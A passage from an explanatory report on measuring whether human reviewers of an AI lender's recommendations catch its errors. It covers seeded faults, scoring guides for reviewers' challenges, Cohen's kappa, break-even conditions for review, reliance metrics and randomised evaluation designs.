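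Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial judgements, though these remained about as accurate, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Each disagreement with a system that was supposedly 96% accurate may have made them doubt themselves instead of the system. A reviewer at the lender who knows the system's excellent record could react the same way.

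Recording a first judgement is still useful for measurement because, as in the two-stage test, it shows whether a reviewer who confirmed a seeded refusal started with the right answer and changed it, or wanted to refuse the application from the start. The lender could ask for a first judgement on a random tenth of files and compare the catch rate on those files with the rate on the rest to see whether the extra step helps.

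### One proposed set of indicators

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) combines planted errors with other evidence. It is about software security, where AI models increasingly write code, defend it and test it for weaknesses, but most of its conditions for effective human review apply to any reviewer.

| Condition | Requirement | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises regularly | Unaided catch rate on seeded faults |
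| Time | She has longer than a competent reviewer needs | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | She can see the evidence, where it came from, how uncertain the machine is and what limits apply to its actions | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement before verdict | She records her view before the machine's recommendation appears | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement |
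| Vigilance | She encounters seeded faults and varying reliability | Catch rate over time; override rate against the machine's error rate |
| Organisational independence | She and the person accountable for the system are outside the team that builds or runs it | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | Someone can stop the system in time, and has practised it | Time to halt in drills; log of drills |

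The table is a proposal, and Ghanem reports no experiment that tests it. Its main advantage is showing records and catch rates side by side. Team B would look vigilant on override rate alone, but it would catch only about 4% of the planted errors. The row on judgement before verdict needs more caution. Ghanem cites Buçinca and others in support, but the heart-sound experiment suggests that an organisation could meet this requirement in every case without catching more errors.

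Ghanem sets no minimum catch rate, and one figure probably wouldn't suit every organisation. The lender might accept a 50% catch rate for slightly oversized overdrafts but not for mortgages.

### Failures that nobody imagined

Planted errors can only represent failures that someone thought of. If nobody at a lender knows that its system ignores income from a second job, nobody will plant that error, and reviewers could catch every planted error while missing every real case of this one. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real errors of the same type, because people tend to plant errors they would recognise themselves.

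Ghanem proposes a ratio that can reveal the second problem. He calls it the coincident-failure ratio (ρ), and for the lender it would be

ρ = miss rate on the system's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors.

To find the numerator, senior underwriters re-decide a random sample of ordinary files without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. Suppose they re-decide 1,000 files and find 40 wrong recommendations, of which reviewers missed 30, or 75%. If reviewers missed 100 of 200 seeds, or 50%, then ρ = 75/50 = 1.5. With only 40 real errors, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.2 and 1.9, but across that whole range the seeds make reviewers look better than they are.

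A high ratio may mean that the seeds were too obvious, or that the reviewers and the system tend to make mistakes on the same cases. For instance, both might misjudge an applicant with three part-time jobs and irregular hours. The lender can examine the 30 missed errors to find out which explanation fits, and model new seeds on them. The random sample may also reveal faults that weren't on the list.

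However, the senior underwriters can share the reviewers' blind spots, and having them decide a case again won't expose a forged payslip that everyone believes. Reviewers can also learn what the seeds look like and prepare for them, so Ghanem recommends keeping the set confidential and rotating it. He would also measure ρ again whenever the model changes, because an update can change the kinds of errors the system makes, while last year's seeds still test for the old ones.

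## Scoring the quality of reviewers' challenges

A reviewer who overrides a seeded refusal may have noticed the misread wage, or she may just have liked the applicant's covering letter. Her catch rate rises either way. Confirmations are just as ambiguous. Suppose the system recommends refusing an applicant who earns £2,000 a month because the monthly repayments of £1,000 would exceed the lender's limit of 40% of income. The reviewer notices that the system has left out £200 of regular overtime, works out that the repayments would still take 45% of his income, and confirms the refusal. She has found a real limitation and weighed it properly, but the log entry would look the same if she had confirmed the refusal without reading it.

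To tell such cases apart, the lender has to examine reviewers' *challenges*, which are their stated objections to, or questions about, a recommendation or its limitations. Reviewers can raise challenges when they confirm a recommendation as well as when they override it. Someone has to read and score the challenges, which takes more work than counting overrides, and the scores are useful only if different readers would give roughly the same ones.

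### Effective challenge in bank supervision

In 2011, American bank supervisors made good challenges a formal expectation for the quantitative models that banks use for lending, valuing investments and similar purposes. Their guidance, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The guidance gives two signs that a bank checks its models well. Objective, knowledgeable people review the models critically, and the bank acts on the issues they raise, so excellent objections that nobody acted on would meet only the first.

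The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained the three ingredients in its examiners' handbook, *Model Risk Management* (2021). Incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the people who build the model, and when pay and corporate culture support them. Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skills. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and support from senior management. These match three of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out for effective oversight (intentions, knowledge and power), but none matches self-control, which is also one of their conditions.

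Examiners looked for all this mainly in documents. They read board minutes for evidence that directors had deliberated on significant issues and challenged management when necessary. They checked whether the bank's policies required it to document problems with models and how it resolved them, and they read reports on unresolved problems. If one manager oversaw both the developers and the people checking their work, examiners could expect an additional control, such as a committee that settled disagreements by a vote from which that manager usually abstained. The lender could do something similar on a small scale by tracing ten serious objections from the reviewer's note to the final answer, recording who received each one, whether that person could act on it, and what changed.

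The American rules have since become looser. On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, and according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew the OCC handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but describes it as requiring expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Incentives now appear only as a possible conflict of interest. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that drafted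 loan decisions.

Both versions are about experts who examine a model, not staff who check its recommendations one at a time, and neither includes a scale for rating a challenge. Research on AI governance doesn't provide one either. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They found that the studies shared no metrics, and that technical researchers measure hallucination and bias while governance researchers don't measure oversight or redress.

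### A scoring guide with anchored levels

The lender can write its own guide. Graders will apply it more consistently if each level has an *anchor*, a short description of what earns that score. The guide below covers five qualities.

| Quality | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific fault or limitation | Only expresses doubt | Names an area, such as income | Says what is wrong or missing |
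| Is factually correct | The file contradicts it | Partly right, or too vague to check | The grader can confirm it |
| Matters to the outcome | Would change nothing even if true | Might change the decision | Would change the decision if true |
| Cites evidence from the file | None | Mentions a document | Points to the entry, so that anyone can find it |
| Gets an answer or a change | No response | An acknowledgement without reasons | A reasoned answer, or a correction of the fault |

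In the £600 payslip example, the system recommends refusing the applicant because it treats a week's wage as a month's. Two reviewers override the refusal. The first writes, "The income figure looks odd to me, and the system has been wrong before. I think we should approve." Her team leader replies, "Noted." The second writes, "The system used £600 as monthly income. The bank statement shows £600 from the employer every Friday, so monthly income is about £2,600, above our £2,000 minimum for this loan." An analyst checks the statement and corrects the figure.

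| Quality | Generic objection | Specific objection |
|---|---|---|
| Names a specific fault | 1 (points to income, but not to the mistake) | 2 |
| Is factually correct | 1 (too vague to check) | 2 |
| Matters to the outcome | 1 (an income error might matter) | 2 |
| Cites evidence | 0 | 2 |
| Gets an answer or a change | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

Both overrides were right, so they count equally toward the hit rate. But only the second reviewer has shown that she found the fault, and only her note gives the system's maintainers something to fix.

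A challenge can earn a high total even when it is wrong. Suppose a third reviewer, working on another refusal, writes that the system has counted a £5,000 car loan twice, and cites both entries in the credit report, but the applicant has two car loans. The objection is specific, would change the decision if it were true, and points to the evidence, so it earns 6 of the 8 points for the first four qualities, twice as many as the generic objection. Yet accepting it would lead the lender to approve a loan the applicant can't afford. The lender should therefore call a challenge substantive only if it scores 2 for correctness and at least 1 each for specificity, importance and evidence.

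The fifth quality belongs in a separate column because it partly depends on other people. For example, a perfect objection may get no answer because the analyst is on holiday. If most of the lender's substantive challenges score 0 or 1 on it, the fault lies with the organisation rather than its reviewers.

A question can score as highly as an objection. For example, "The payslip doesn't give a pay period. Is £600 a week's wage?" identifies what is missing, is correct about the document, and would change the decision if the answer were yes. Graders should judge a question's correctness by its premise. They should also not see the reviewer's name, since it's hard to give a respected colleague a 0.

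### Reasons for accepting a recommendation

The lender should ask reviewers for reasons when they confirm a recommendation as well as when they override it. Asking only about overrides would cover just 300 files a quarter and leave out every error the reviewers missed. It would also encourage reviewers to confirm recommendations to avoid paperwork. Requiring a similar amount of writing for either decision would remove that incentive.

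The form needs a question that a reviewer can't answer by repeating the recommendation, such as "What is the best argument against this recommendation, and why isn't it enough?" In the overtime case, the reviewer might write, "System left out £200 overtime (January to March payslips). Repayments still 45% of income, limit 40%." Graders can score this answer with the same guide, except that she earns two points for the third quality by correctly showing that the limitation *doesn't* change the outcome.

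Most recommendations have nothing seriously wrong with them, so "none found" has to be an acceptable answer, or reviewers will start inventing limitations. A reviewer who gives that answer should add what she checked, for example "Income matches payslips and bank statement." Graders can't score that statement as a challenge, but they can check whether it's true. If the file was seeded with a misread wage, the statement is false, and the lender knows that the reviewer either compared the documents badly or didn't compare them.

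At two minutes a file, writing the notes would take each reviewer about 33 hours a quarter, or four working days. If that's too much, the lender could require notes only for recommended refusals. That would take each reviewer about ten hours, but the lender would learn less about wrongly approved loans. Grading takes less time overall because a sample is enough. If two graders each spent five minutes on all 300 overrides and a random 300 confirmations, they would need 100 hours in total.

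### Whether graders agree with each other

Suppose two graders independently read the same 100 challenges and decide whether each is substantive.

| | Grader B: substantive | Grader B: not substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: substantive | 40 | 15 |
| Grader A: not substantive | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 of the 100, but they would agree on many even if they weren't reading the challenges. Each calls 55% of them substantive. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would say "substantive" 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time and "not substantive" 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time, which makes 50.5% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the graders covered:

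κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 challenges, the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.21 to 0.58.

The lender should look at the table as well as kappa, because kappa doesn't show why the graders disagree. If Grader A had called all 30 disputed challenges substantive, kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.44, but Grader A would have rated 70% of the challenges substantive and the other grader only 40%. That problem is fairly easy to fix because A is more lenient. In the original table, neither grader is more lenient, so they must be reading the guide differently from case to case.

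Kappa also depends on the mix of challenges. Suppose two graders assess 100 challenges. They both call 70 substantive and disagree on the other 30, with each grader calling 15 of those substantive. They agree 70% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is 74.5%, so kappa is −0.18. A set of challenges for testing graders should therefore include plenty of weak ones.

For the scores of 0, 1 and 2, the lender can measure the graders' agreement with *weighted kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a split between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as a split between 0 and 1. The lender should calculate kappa separately for each quality. If the graders agree about evidence but not about importance, they can rewrite the anchors for importance and test themselves again on new challenges, because they would remember what they had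 agreed about the old ones.

If a single grader's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.57 for the average of two graders and 0.8 for the average of six. The lender is unlikely to pay six people to read every note, so it should use the scores to describe the team and find which faults reviewers overlook, not to rank individual reviewers.

### What scientific peer review has learned

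Journals have been scoring their reviewers' criticism since at least the 1980s. The Review Quality Instrument (RQI) consists of eight questions about a reviewer's report, each scored from 1 to 5. An editor rates how far the reviewer discussed the importance of the research question, the originality of the paper, the strengths and weaknesses of the method, and the interpretation of the results. The editor also rates the reviewer's comments on the writing and presentation, their constructiveness and tone, and how many of the comments the reviewer backed up with examples from the paper. The scale for these examples runs from "none substantiated" to "all substantiated", much like the lender's scale for evidence. But the editor does not directly rate whether the comments were correct, so a thorough, courteous and mistaken report could get a good score.

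In *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (2015), Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues had two senior editorial staff rate 800 reports from three biology and medical journals. For the first two journals, the raters did not formally discuss how to use the instrument, and their weighted kappas were generally around 0.4 or higher. Before rating reports for the third, they settled what each score meant. Agreement was stronger for six of the eight questions but still moderate. The lender should expect something similar, since defining the scores helps but raters still have to use judgement.

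One result depended on who rated the reports. Reports for a journal that published reviewers' names scored 5% higher overall than reports for a similar journal that kept reviewers anonymous. The difference was statistically significant in one rater's scores (p = 0.02) but not in the other's (p = 0.39), and Kowalczuk and colleagues accept that the difference may not be real.

More importantly for the lender, Kowalczuk and colleagues found that reviewers who wrote equally good reports could differ in how lenient their verdicts were. Reviewers suggested by a paper's own authors wrote reports about as good as other reviewers' reports, but were much more likely to recommend acceptance. At the first two journals, about two-thirds of them recommended acceptance and only 2–5% recommended rejection. A loan reviewer could likewise write excellent notes and still be far too ready to confirm the AI's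 decisions, so the lender also needs the hit rate and the false-override rate.

The published instruments are a weak basis for a new scale. Superchi, González and colleagues (2019), in *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports*, found 24 tools, none of which defined "quality". Sixteen had no scoring instructions, and only three had any reported validation. Of the 18 tools with several items, eleven rated how detailed or thorough the comments were, but only one covered whether the reviewer had commented on the statistics. Agreement between raters was 0.83 for one version of the RQI, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.67 for a later version, depending on the question. The lender therefore has to measure the reliability of its own scale instead of using a published figure.

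Peer reviewers look worse when tested with planted errors than when their reviews are rated. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer spotted more than five. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites two further experiments. In one, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that an invented paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results. In the other, reviewers found an average of three of nine major errors. Some of those reviewers may have written detailed and constructive comments about other parts of the paper, which would raise their RQI scores.

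The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, who received training, mentoring or feedback on their reports. Overall, these interventions had no effect on the rated quality of the reports. But the results differed widely between trials and many participants dropped out, so some kinds of training may still work. Noisy ratings also make a modest improvement hard to detect.

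A better design combines planted errors with written criticism. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* put ten deliberate errors into each of five papers from the journal *Neurology*, many of which broke published guidelines on how to report a study. The first and last papers were both randomised trials, so that the researchers could compare reviews of similar material. The lender could likewise plant errors that break its own underwriting policy, which would give its graders a written rule to check each objection against.

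### Code review and what happens after a comment

Software companies can judge criticism more easily because they can see whether programmers act on it. In code review, a programmer's colleagues comment on a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) asked Microsoft developers which comments they found useful, then built a program to classify 1.5 million comments from five projects. The program relied partly on whether the programmer later changed the code near the comment. The share of useful comments rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. It was lower for changes that involved more files.

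The lender could similarly count how many challenges led someone to correct a figure or the system. The count needs no graders, but it favours objections that are easy to satisfy. An analyst can correct a misspelt street name in seconds, whereas a reviewer who points out that the system undervalues seasonal work may wait a year for a change. The count should include only challenges that matter to the outcome. The Microsoft result about large changes is also a reason to compare scores for thick and thin files before concluding that a reviewer has become careless.

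### Language models as graders

A language model could grade every challenge in the time people need to grade a sample. The largest test of something similar was at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, used language models to look for vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in human reviews, and offered feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them more informative.

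This is good evidence that models can help people write more specific criticism, but weaker evidence that models can tell whether the criticism is right. Irrelevant details may also sway them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the most susceptible model was swayed by the length of the accompanying account.

Before using an AI grader, the lender should compare it with a panel of people. Suppose the panel rates 55 of 100 challenges as substantive and 45 as not. The AI grader agrees on 53 of the 55, but also rates 20 of the other 45 as substantive. It agrees with the panel 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, which is better than the agreement between the two human graders. Yet a lender relying on it would report that 73% of the challenges were substantive, when the panel's figure is 55%. The AI grader's rejections are much more reliable than its approvals, because the panel agrees with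 25 of its 27 rejections. The lender could therefore use it to reject empty challenges and have people grade the rest.

Altered challenges can also show whether the grader checks claims against the file and whether it rewards length. Changing "every Friday" to "on the last day of each month" in the specific objection should lower its correctness score from 2 to 0, provided the grader has the bank statement. Adding a hundred words of polite padding should not change any score.

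### Can written reasons be trusted?

People often decide first and find reasons afterwards. In a European Commission forum discussion that began with Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), one participant, Shiraki, warns that people can later rewrite a rationale to match the outcome, and argues that a rationale which records only the conclusion is just a label. Another, Priem, adds that some facts, such as what was on the screen and whether the decision was still reversible, are lost unless the software captures them at the time. These are opinions, not findings, but the advice is sound. The lender's software should save the decision, the reason and the information the reviewer had together, and prevent later changes.

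That stops a reviewer from improving her reasons after a complaint, but not from making them up just before she clicks. Seeded errors partly solve this. If the planted fault is a misread wage and her note identifies it, she has found it, even if she started with a hunch and looked for support later. If she overrides the refusal because the applicant "seems responsible", she reached the right result by luck. This test works less well for real errors, because a file may contain several faults and nobody knows beforehand which one she should name.

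For ordinary files, the lender can check whether a reviewer applies her reasons consistently. Suppose she refuses four recommended loans, citing the applicants' job changes within the past year, but approves 36 others whose applicants had also changed jobs. The job changes alone probably didn't decide the four refusals. There may be a good explanation, such as the four loans being larger. But if the four applicants differ from the other 36 only in belonging to the same ethnic minority, the reviewer may be discriminating, even though her notes look respectable.

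A reviewer can also have a chatbot write her reasons. A chatbot that has the file can produce specific objections with references to documents, and a plausible reason for confirming almost any decision. In the training study *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, doctoral students had to write their test reviews alone but could use any other resources they liked. A lender with such a rule would have to decide whether it allows chatbots.

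If the chatbot finds a real fault, the lender should keep the objection because it benefits the applicant. But the objection is then no evidence that the *reviewer* can find faults, so the lender should ask her to record what help she had. It can also talk to her about a few randomly chosen files on the same day, with her note out of sight, and ask which figure was wrong and how she knew. Someone who only pasted the text will struggle to answer. Seeded errors also help, particularly for testing confirmations. If she submits a note confirming that the income matches the payslips in a file where the lender has made sure that it doesn't, neither she nor the chatbot compared the two properly.

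Graders may also give higher scores to better writers. A reviewer working in her second language may find every misread wage but describe it in clumsy fragments, while a colleague writes elegant generalities. The anchors are meant to stop the colleague from scoring higher. Under them, "£600 weekly not monthly, see bank stmt, paid Fridays. Real income £2,600, min £2,000" earns the same eight points as the specific objection written in full sentences. To check whether graders follow the anchors, the lender can have someone rewrite 50 challenges in plain, uniform language without changing their content, and give the two versions to different graders. If the clumsy writers' scores rise and the elegant writers' scores fall, the graders have been marking style. The lender could then replace the text box with four short fields: the figure or fact in dispute, what it should be, where the evidence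 is, and what difference it makes.

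## Finding out whether review improved the decisions

A reviewer can write excellent challenges and still leave the lender worse off if her wrong overrides outnumber her right ones. To find out whether review helps, the lender has to compare the decisions it made with review to those it would have made on the same files without review. It should also compare them to the decisions the reviewers would have made without the AI, because the system may add nothing to their judgement.

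Suppose all ten reviewers judge loans as accurately as the reviewer from the unaided test, who was right on 60% of the files the system got wrong and 92% of those it got right.

| Who decides the 10,000 files | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The system alone | 400 |
| The reviewers alone | 928 |
| Team C with the system's recommendations | 400 |
| A team with a 50% hit rate and a 1% false-override rate | about 300 |

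Team C made 528 fewer mistakes than the reviewers alone, but the lender would have done just as well by confirming every recommendation unread. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes synergy from "augmentation", which is an improvement over people alone. Team C achieved only augmentation. If a supplier shows that its system makes loan officers more accurate, that is evidence of augmentation, but it doesn't show whether the loan officers make the system more accurate.

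### The break-even rule

Without review, the share of wrong decisions is the system's error rate, *e*. With review, it is the share of errors the reviewers miss plus the share they introduce:

*e*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *e*)*F*.

This is smaller than *e* only if

*eH* > (1 − *e*)*F*.

The left side is the share of all files on which reviewers correct an error, and the right side is the share on which they introduce one. Team C has a hit rate of 50% and a false-override rate of 2.08%. If the system is wrong 4% of the time, both sides equal 2%, so the team introduces as many errors as it corrects.

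Suppose the developers improve the system until it is wrong in only 1% of files, while Team C's rates stay the same. The team catches 50 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides 2.08% of the 9,900 correct recommendations, or about 206. The lender ends up with 256 wrong decisions, compared with 100 without review, because the system now makes too few errors for the team's corrections to outnumber its wrong overrides. For any team, the break-even error rate is *F*/(*H* + *F*), and review adds errors when the system's error rate is below that.

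Team C might object less often as errors became rarer. But if it got no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, even the best possible criterion for the new system would leave about 94 wrong decisions, and the lender would be paying ten people to prevent six errors a quarter.

Put more simply, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, because every override either corrects an error or introduces one. Team C was right in 200 of 400 overrides with the old system and in 50 of about 256 with the new one. This version of the rule is easier to apply because the lender only has to examine the overridden files.

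### When some errors cost more than others

So far every wrong decision has counted the same. If each error that the reviewers correct would have done *k* times as much harm as each error they introduce, review helps when

*k* × *eH* > (1 − *e*)*F*.

With the improved system, Team C corrects 50 errors and introduces 206, so it does more good than harm if *k* is above about 4.1.

The verdict also depends on whose costs one counts. Go back to the old system, where Team C corrects 200 errors and introduces 200. Suppose 150 of the corrected errors were wrong refusals and 50 were wrong approvals, while 60 of the new errors are wrong refusals and 140 are wrong approvals. Review has then produced 90 fewer wrong refusals and 90 more wrong approvals. If the lender loses £3,000 on a bad loan and forgoes £500 of profit when it refuses a good one, review costs it 90 × £2,500 = £225,000 a quarter. But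 if being wrongly refused does an applicant £4,000 worth of harm, review also spares applicants £360,000, and comes out £135,000 ahead. (An unaffordable loan harms the borrower too, and counting that could reverse the verdict again.)

The lender can report the range of weights for which review is worthwhile, rather than defend one set of weights. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) take this approach to bail decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. They test which ratios of weights would favour a judge and which an algorithm, and acknowledge that for some ratios the data don't show which is better.

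### What experiments have found

Most published experiments give the lender little reason to assume that its review passes the test. Vaccaro and her co-authors combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

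The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That is a hypothesis, but it should worry a lender whose reviewers score 91% when its system scores 96%.

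Newer AI doesn't seem to have changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

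Neither average predicts what will happen at the lender, because the results varied greatly between experiments. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because it sets the combination against whichever of people or AI scored higher alone in each experiment. If the two are about equally good, that higher score is partly due to luck.

An exploratory result in the 2026 analysis suggests that combinations do better where people and AI handle different parts of the work. The lender could concentrate its reviewers' time on files where they have information the system lacks, such as applications with a letter from a new employer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a method for deciding which cases to automate and which to give to people with AI help. In its online fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little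 weight and put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. Under the British rules, though, any file that the lender stops reviewing becomes a solely automated decision.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

The lender can use the break-even rule to tell whether review helps, but not why a team falls short. To find out why, it can return to the two-stage test and record each reviewer's first judgement, the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's final judgement.

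Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, name that test's two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and *relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her own answer when only she was right.

Suppose that in 60 files only the system is right at first, and the reviewer switches to its answer in 45 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 45/60 = 0.75. In another 40 files only she is right at first, and she keeps her own answer in 14, so her relative self-reliance is 14/40 = 0.35. She defers to the system almost as often when it is wrong (65%) as when it is right (75%), and with so few files that ten-point difference could easily be chance.

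She ends up right in 45 + 14 = 59 of the 100 disputed files, one fewer than if she had followed the system every time. You can't tell this from the ratios alone, because the result also depends on how many files of each kind there are. If the system had been right in 40 of the disputes and she in 60, the same two ratios would have left her right in 30 + 21 = 51. That is more than the 40 she would have got right by always following the system, but fewer than the 60 she would have got right by ignoring it.

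Combining the two ratios into one score loses the most useful information, because when advice is usually right, people can raise the score just by agreeing more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference, and there was no measurable sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

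The ratios also leave out every file on which the reviewer and the system agree from the start, because *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that one can't infer reliance from those files. For the reviewer in the unaided test, this excludes the 40% of the system's errors that she would have made herself.

There is also no accepted standard for a good ratio. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no consensus on which measures to use. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, often crowd workers, so an average across the studies would be a poor benchmark for professional loan reviewers.

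### What a first judgement costs

Recording a first judgement would take reviewers two minutes a file, as long as writing notes. Doing it for a random tenth of files would take each reviewer a little over three hours a quarter, but would produce few informative files. Among 100 ordinary applications, the reviewer from the unaided test would meet about eight where only the system was right and two or three where only she was. Pooled across ten reviewers, the counts would be about 77 and 24, which is enough for a rough estimate for the team.

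The extra step may also change how people review, so the lender should compare override rates on files with and without it before assuming that the ratios apply to ordinary review.

A reviewer in a hurry can also enter "refuse" as her first judgement without reading anything, then change it to whatever the system recommends. Her record would then show many apparent switches to correct advice, and her relative AI reliance would look very high. If her first judgements are much less accurate than her decisions in the unaided test, this shortcut is a likely reason.

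*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. It describes an experiment by Edström and others in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. An average that barely changes can mean that hardly anyone changed their mind or that good and bad changes cancelled out, and a hospital would need to respond differently to each.

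### Blind second review

The lender's log contains every recommendation, and in nearly every case the recommendation is the decision the lender would have made without review. The lender still needs to find out which decision was right, but only for the files where reviewers overrode the recommendation, because review changed nothing in the others.

The lender can therefore have senior underwriters make a fresh decision on a random sample of overridden files, without seeing the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision or her notes. It should mix in a similar number of confirmed files, so that the underwriters can't assume every file was overridden. If they agree with the reviewer in 67 of 100 overrides, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 75%. The whole interval is above 50%, so review is reducing the number of errors.

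The first decision is hard to hide from the underwriter when the reviewer has added documents to the file. If the reviewer rang an employer and obtained a letter, the underwriter needs to see it, because finding missing information is one of the best reasons to have a reviewer. But an unusual letter is also a clue that someone questioned the recommendation, so the sample should include some confirmed files with extra documents too.

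Blind spots that the underwriters share with the reviewers are a larger problem, because they make review look better than it is and the system look worse. If everyone in the department distrusts seasonal workers, the underwriters will count a reviewer's unjustified refusal of one as a correct override. Competent underwriters will disagree about the right answer for some files, and the lender should report how many.

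### Random assignment

The lender can judge decisions by repayment, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although bad luck can make a sound borrower default. It could randomly send half of its files to reviewers, let the system decide the rest, and compare repayment between the two groups. Comparing this quarter with one before it hired reviewers would be a poor substitute, because the system and the applicants will also have changed.

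A less drastic option is to have people decide every case but randomise whether they see a recommendation. Ben-Michael's team did this in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 arrests. An algorithm rated each person's risk of missing a court date, committing a crime or committing a violent crime, and recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases.

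The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 75% with it, but seeing it made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, in particular by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. So in this court, human review improved on the algorithm's recommendations, but the judge did no better with them than without them. Comparing only the algorithm with the reviewed decisions would have wrongly credited that improvement to the combination of judge and algorithm, rather than to the judge. The data are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method.

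### Loans that nobody made

A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender can't see which refusals were wrong. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. The court had the same problem, because if the judge demanded cash bail, nobody could know how the person would have behaved if released on a signature.

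Random assignment gets round part of the problem. Suppose the lender sends 5,000 files to review and leaves 5,000 to the system.

| | Loans approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 3,500 | 3,400 | 100 |
| With review | 3,530 | 3,440 | 90 |

Review prevented 10 wrong approvals. The lender doesn't know how many applicants were creditworthy, because it never learned how the refused ones would have behaved. But it assigned the files at random, so the number should be about the same in both groups. Forty more creditworthy applicants received loans in the reviewed group, so 40 fewer were wrongly refused. In total, review prevented 50 wrong decisions. Ben-Michael's team use the same reasoning to compare the judge's decisions with and without the algorithm. It requires that applicants don't know which group they are in, since knowing might affect how they behave.

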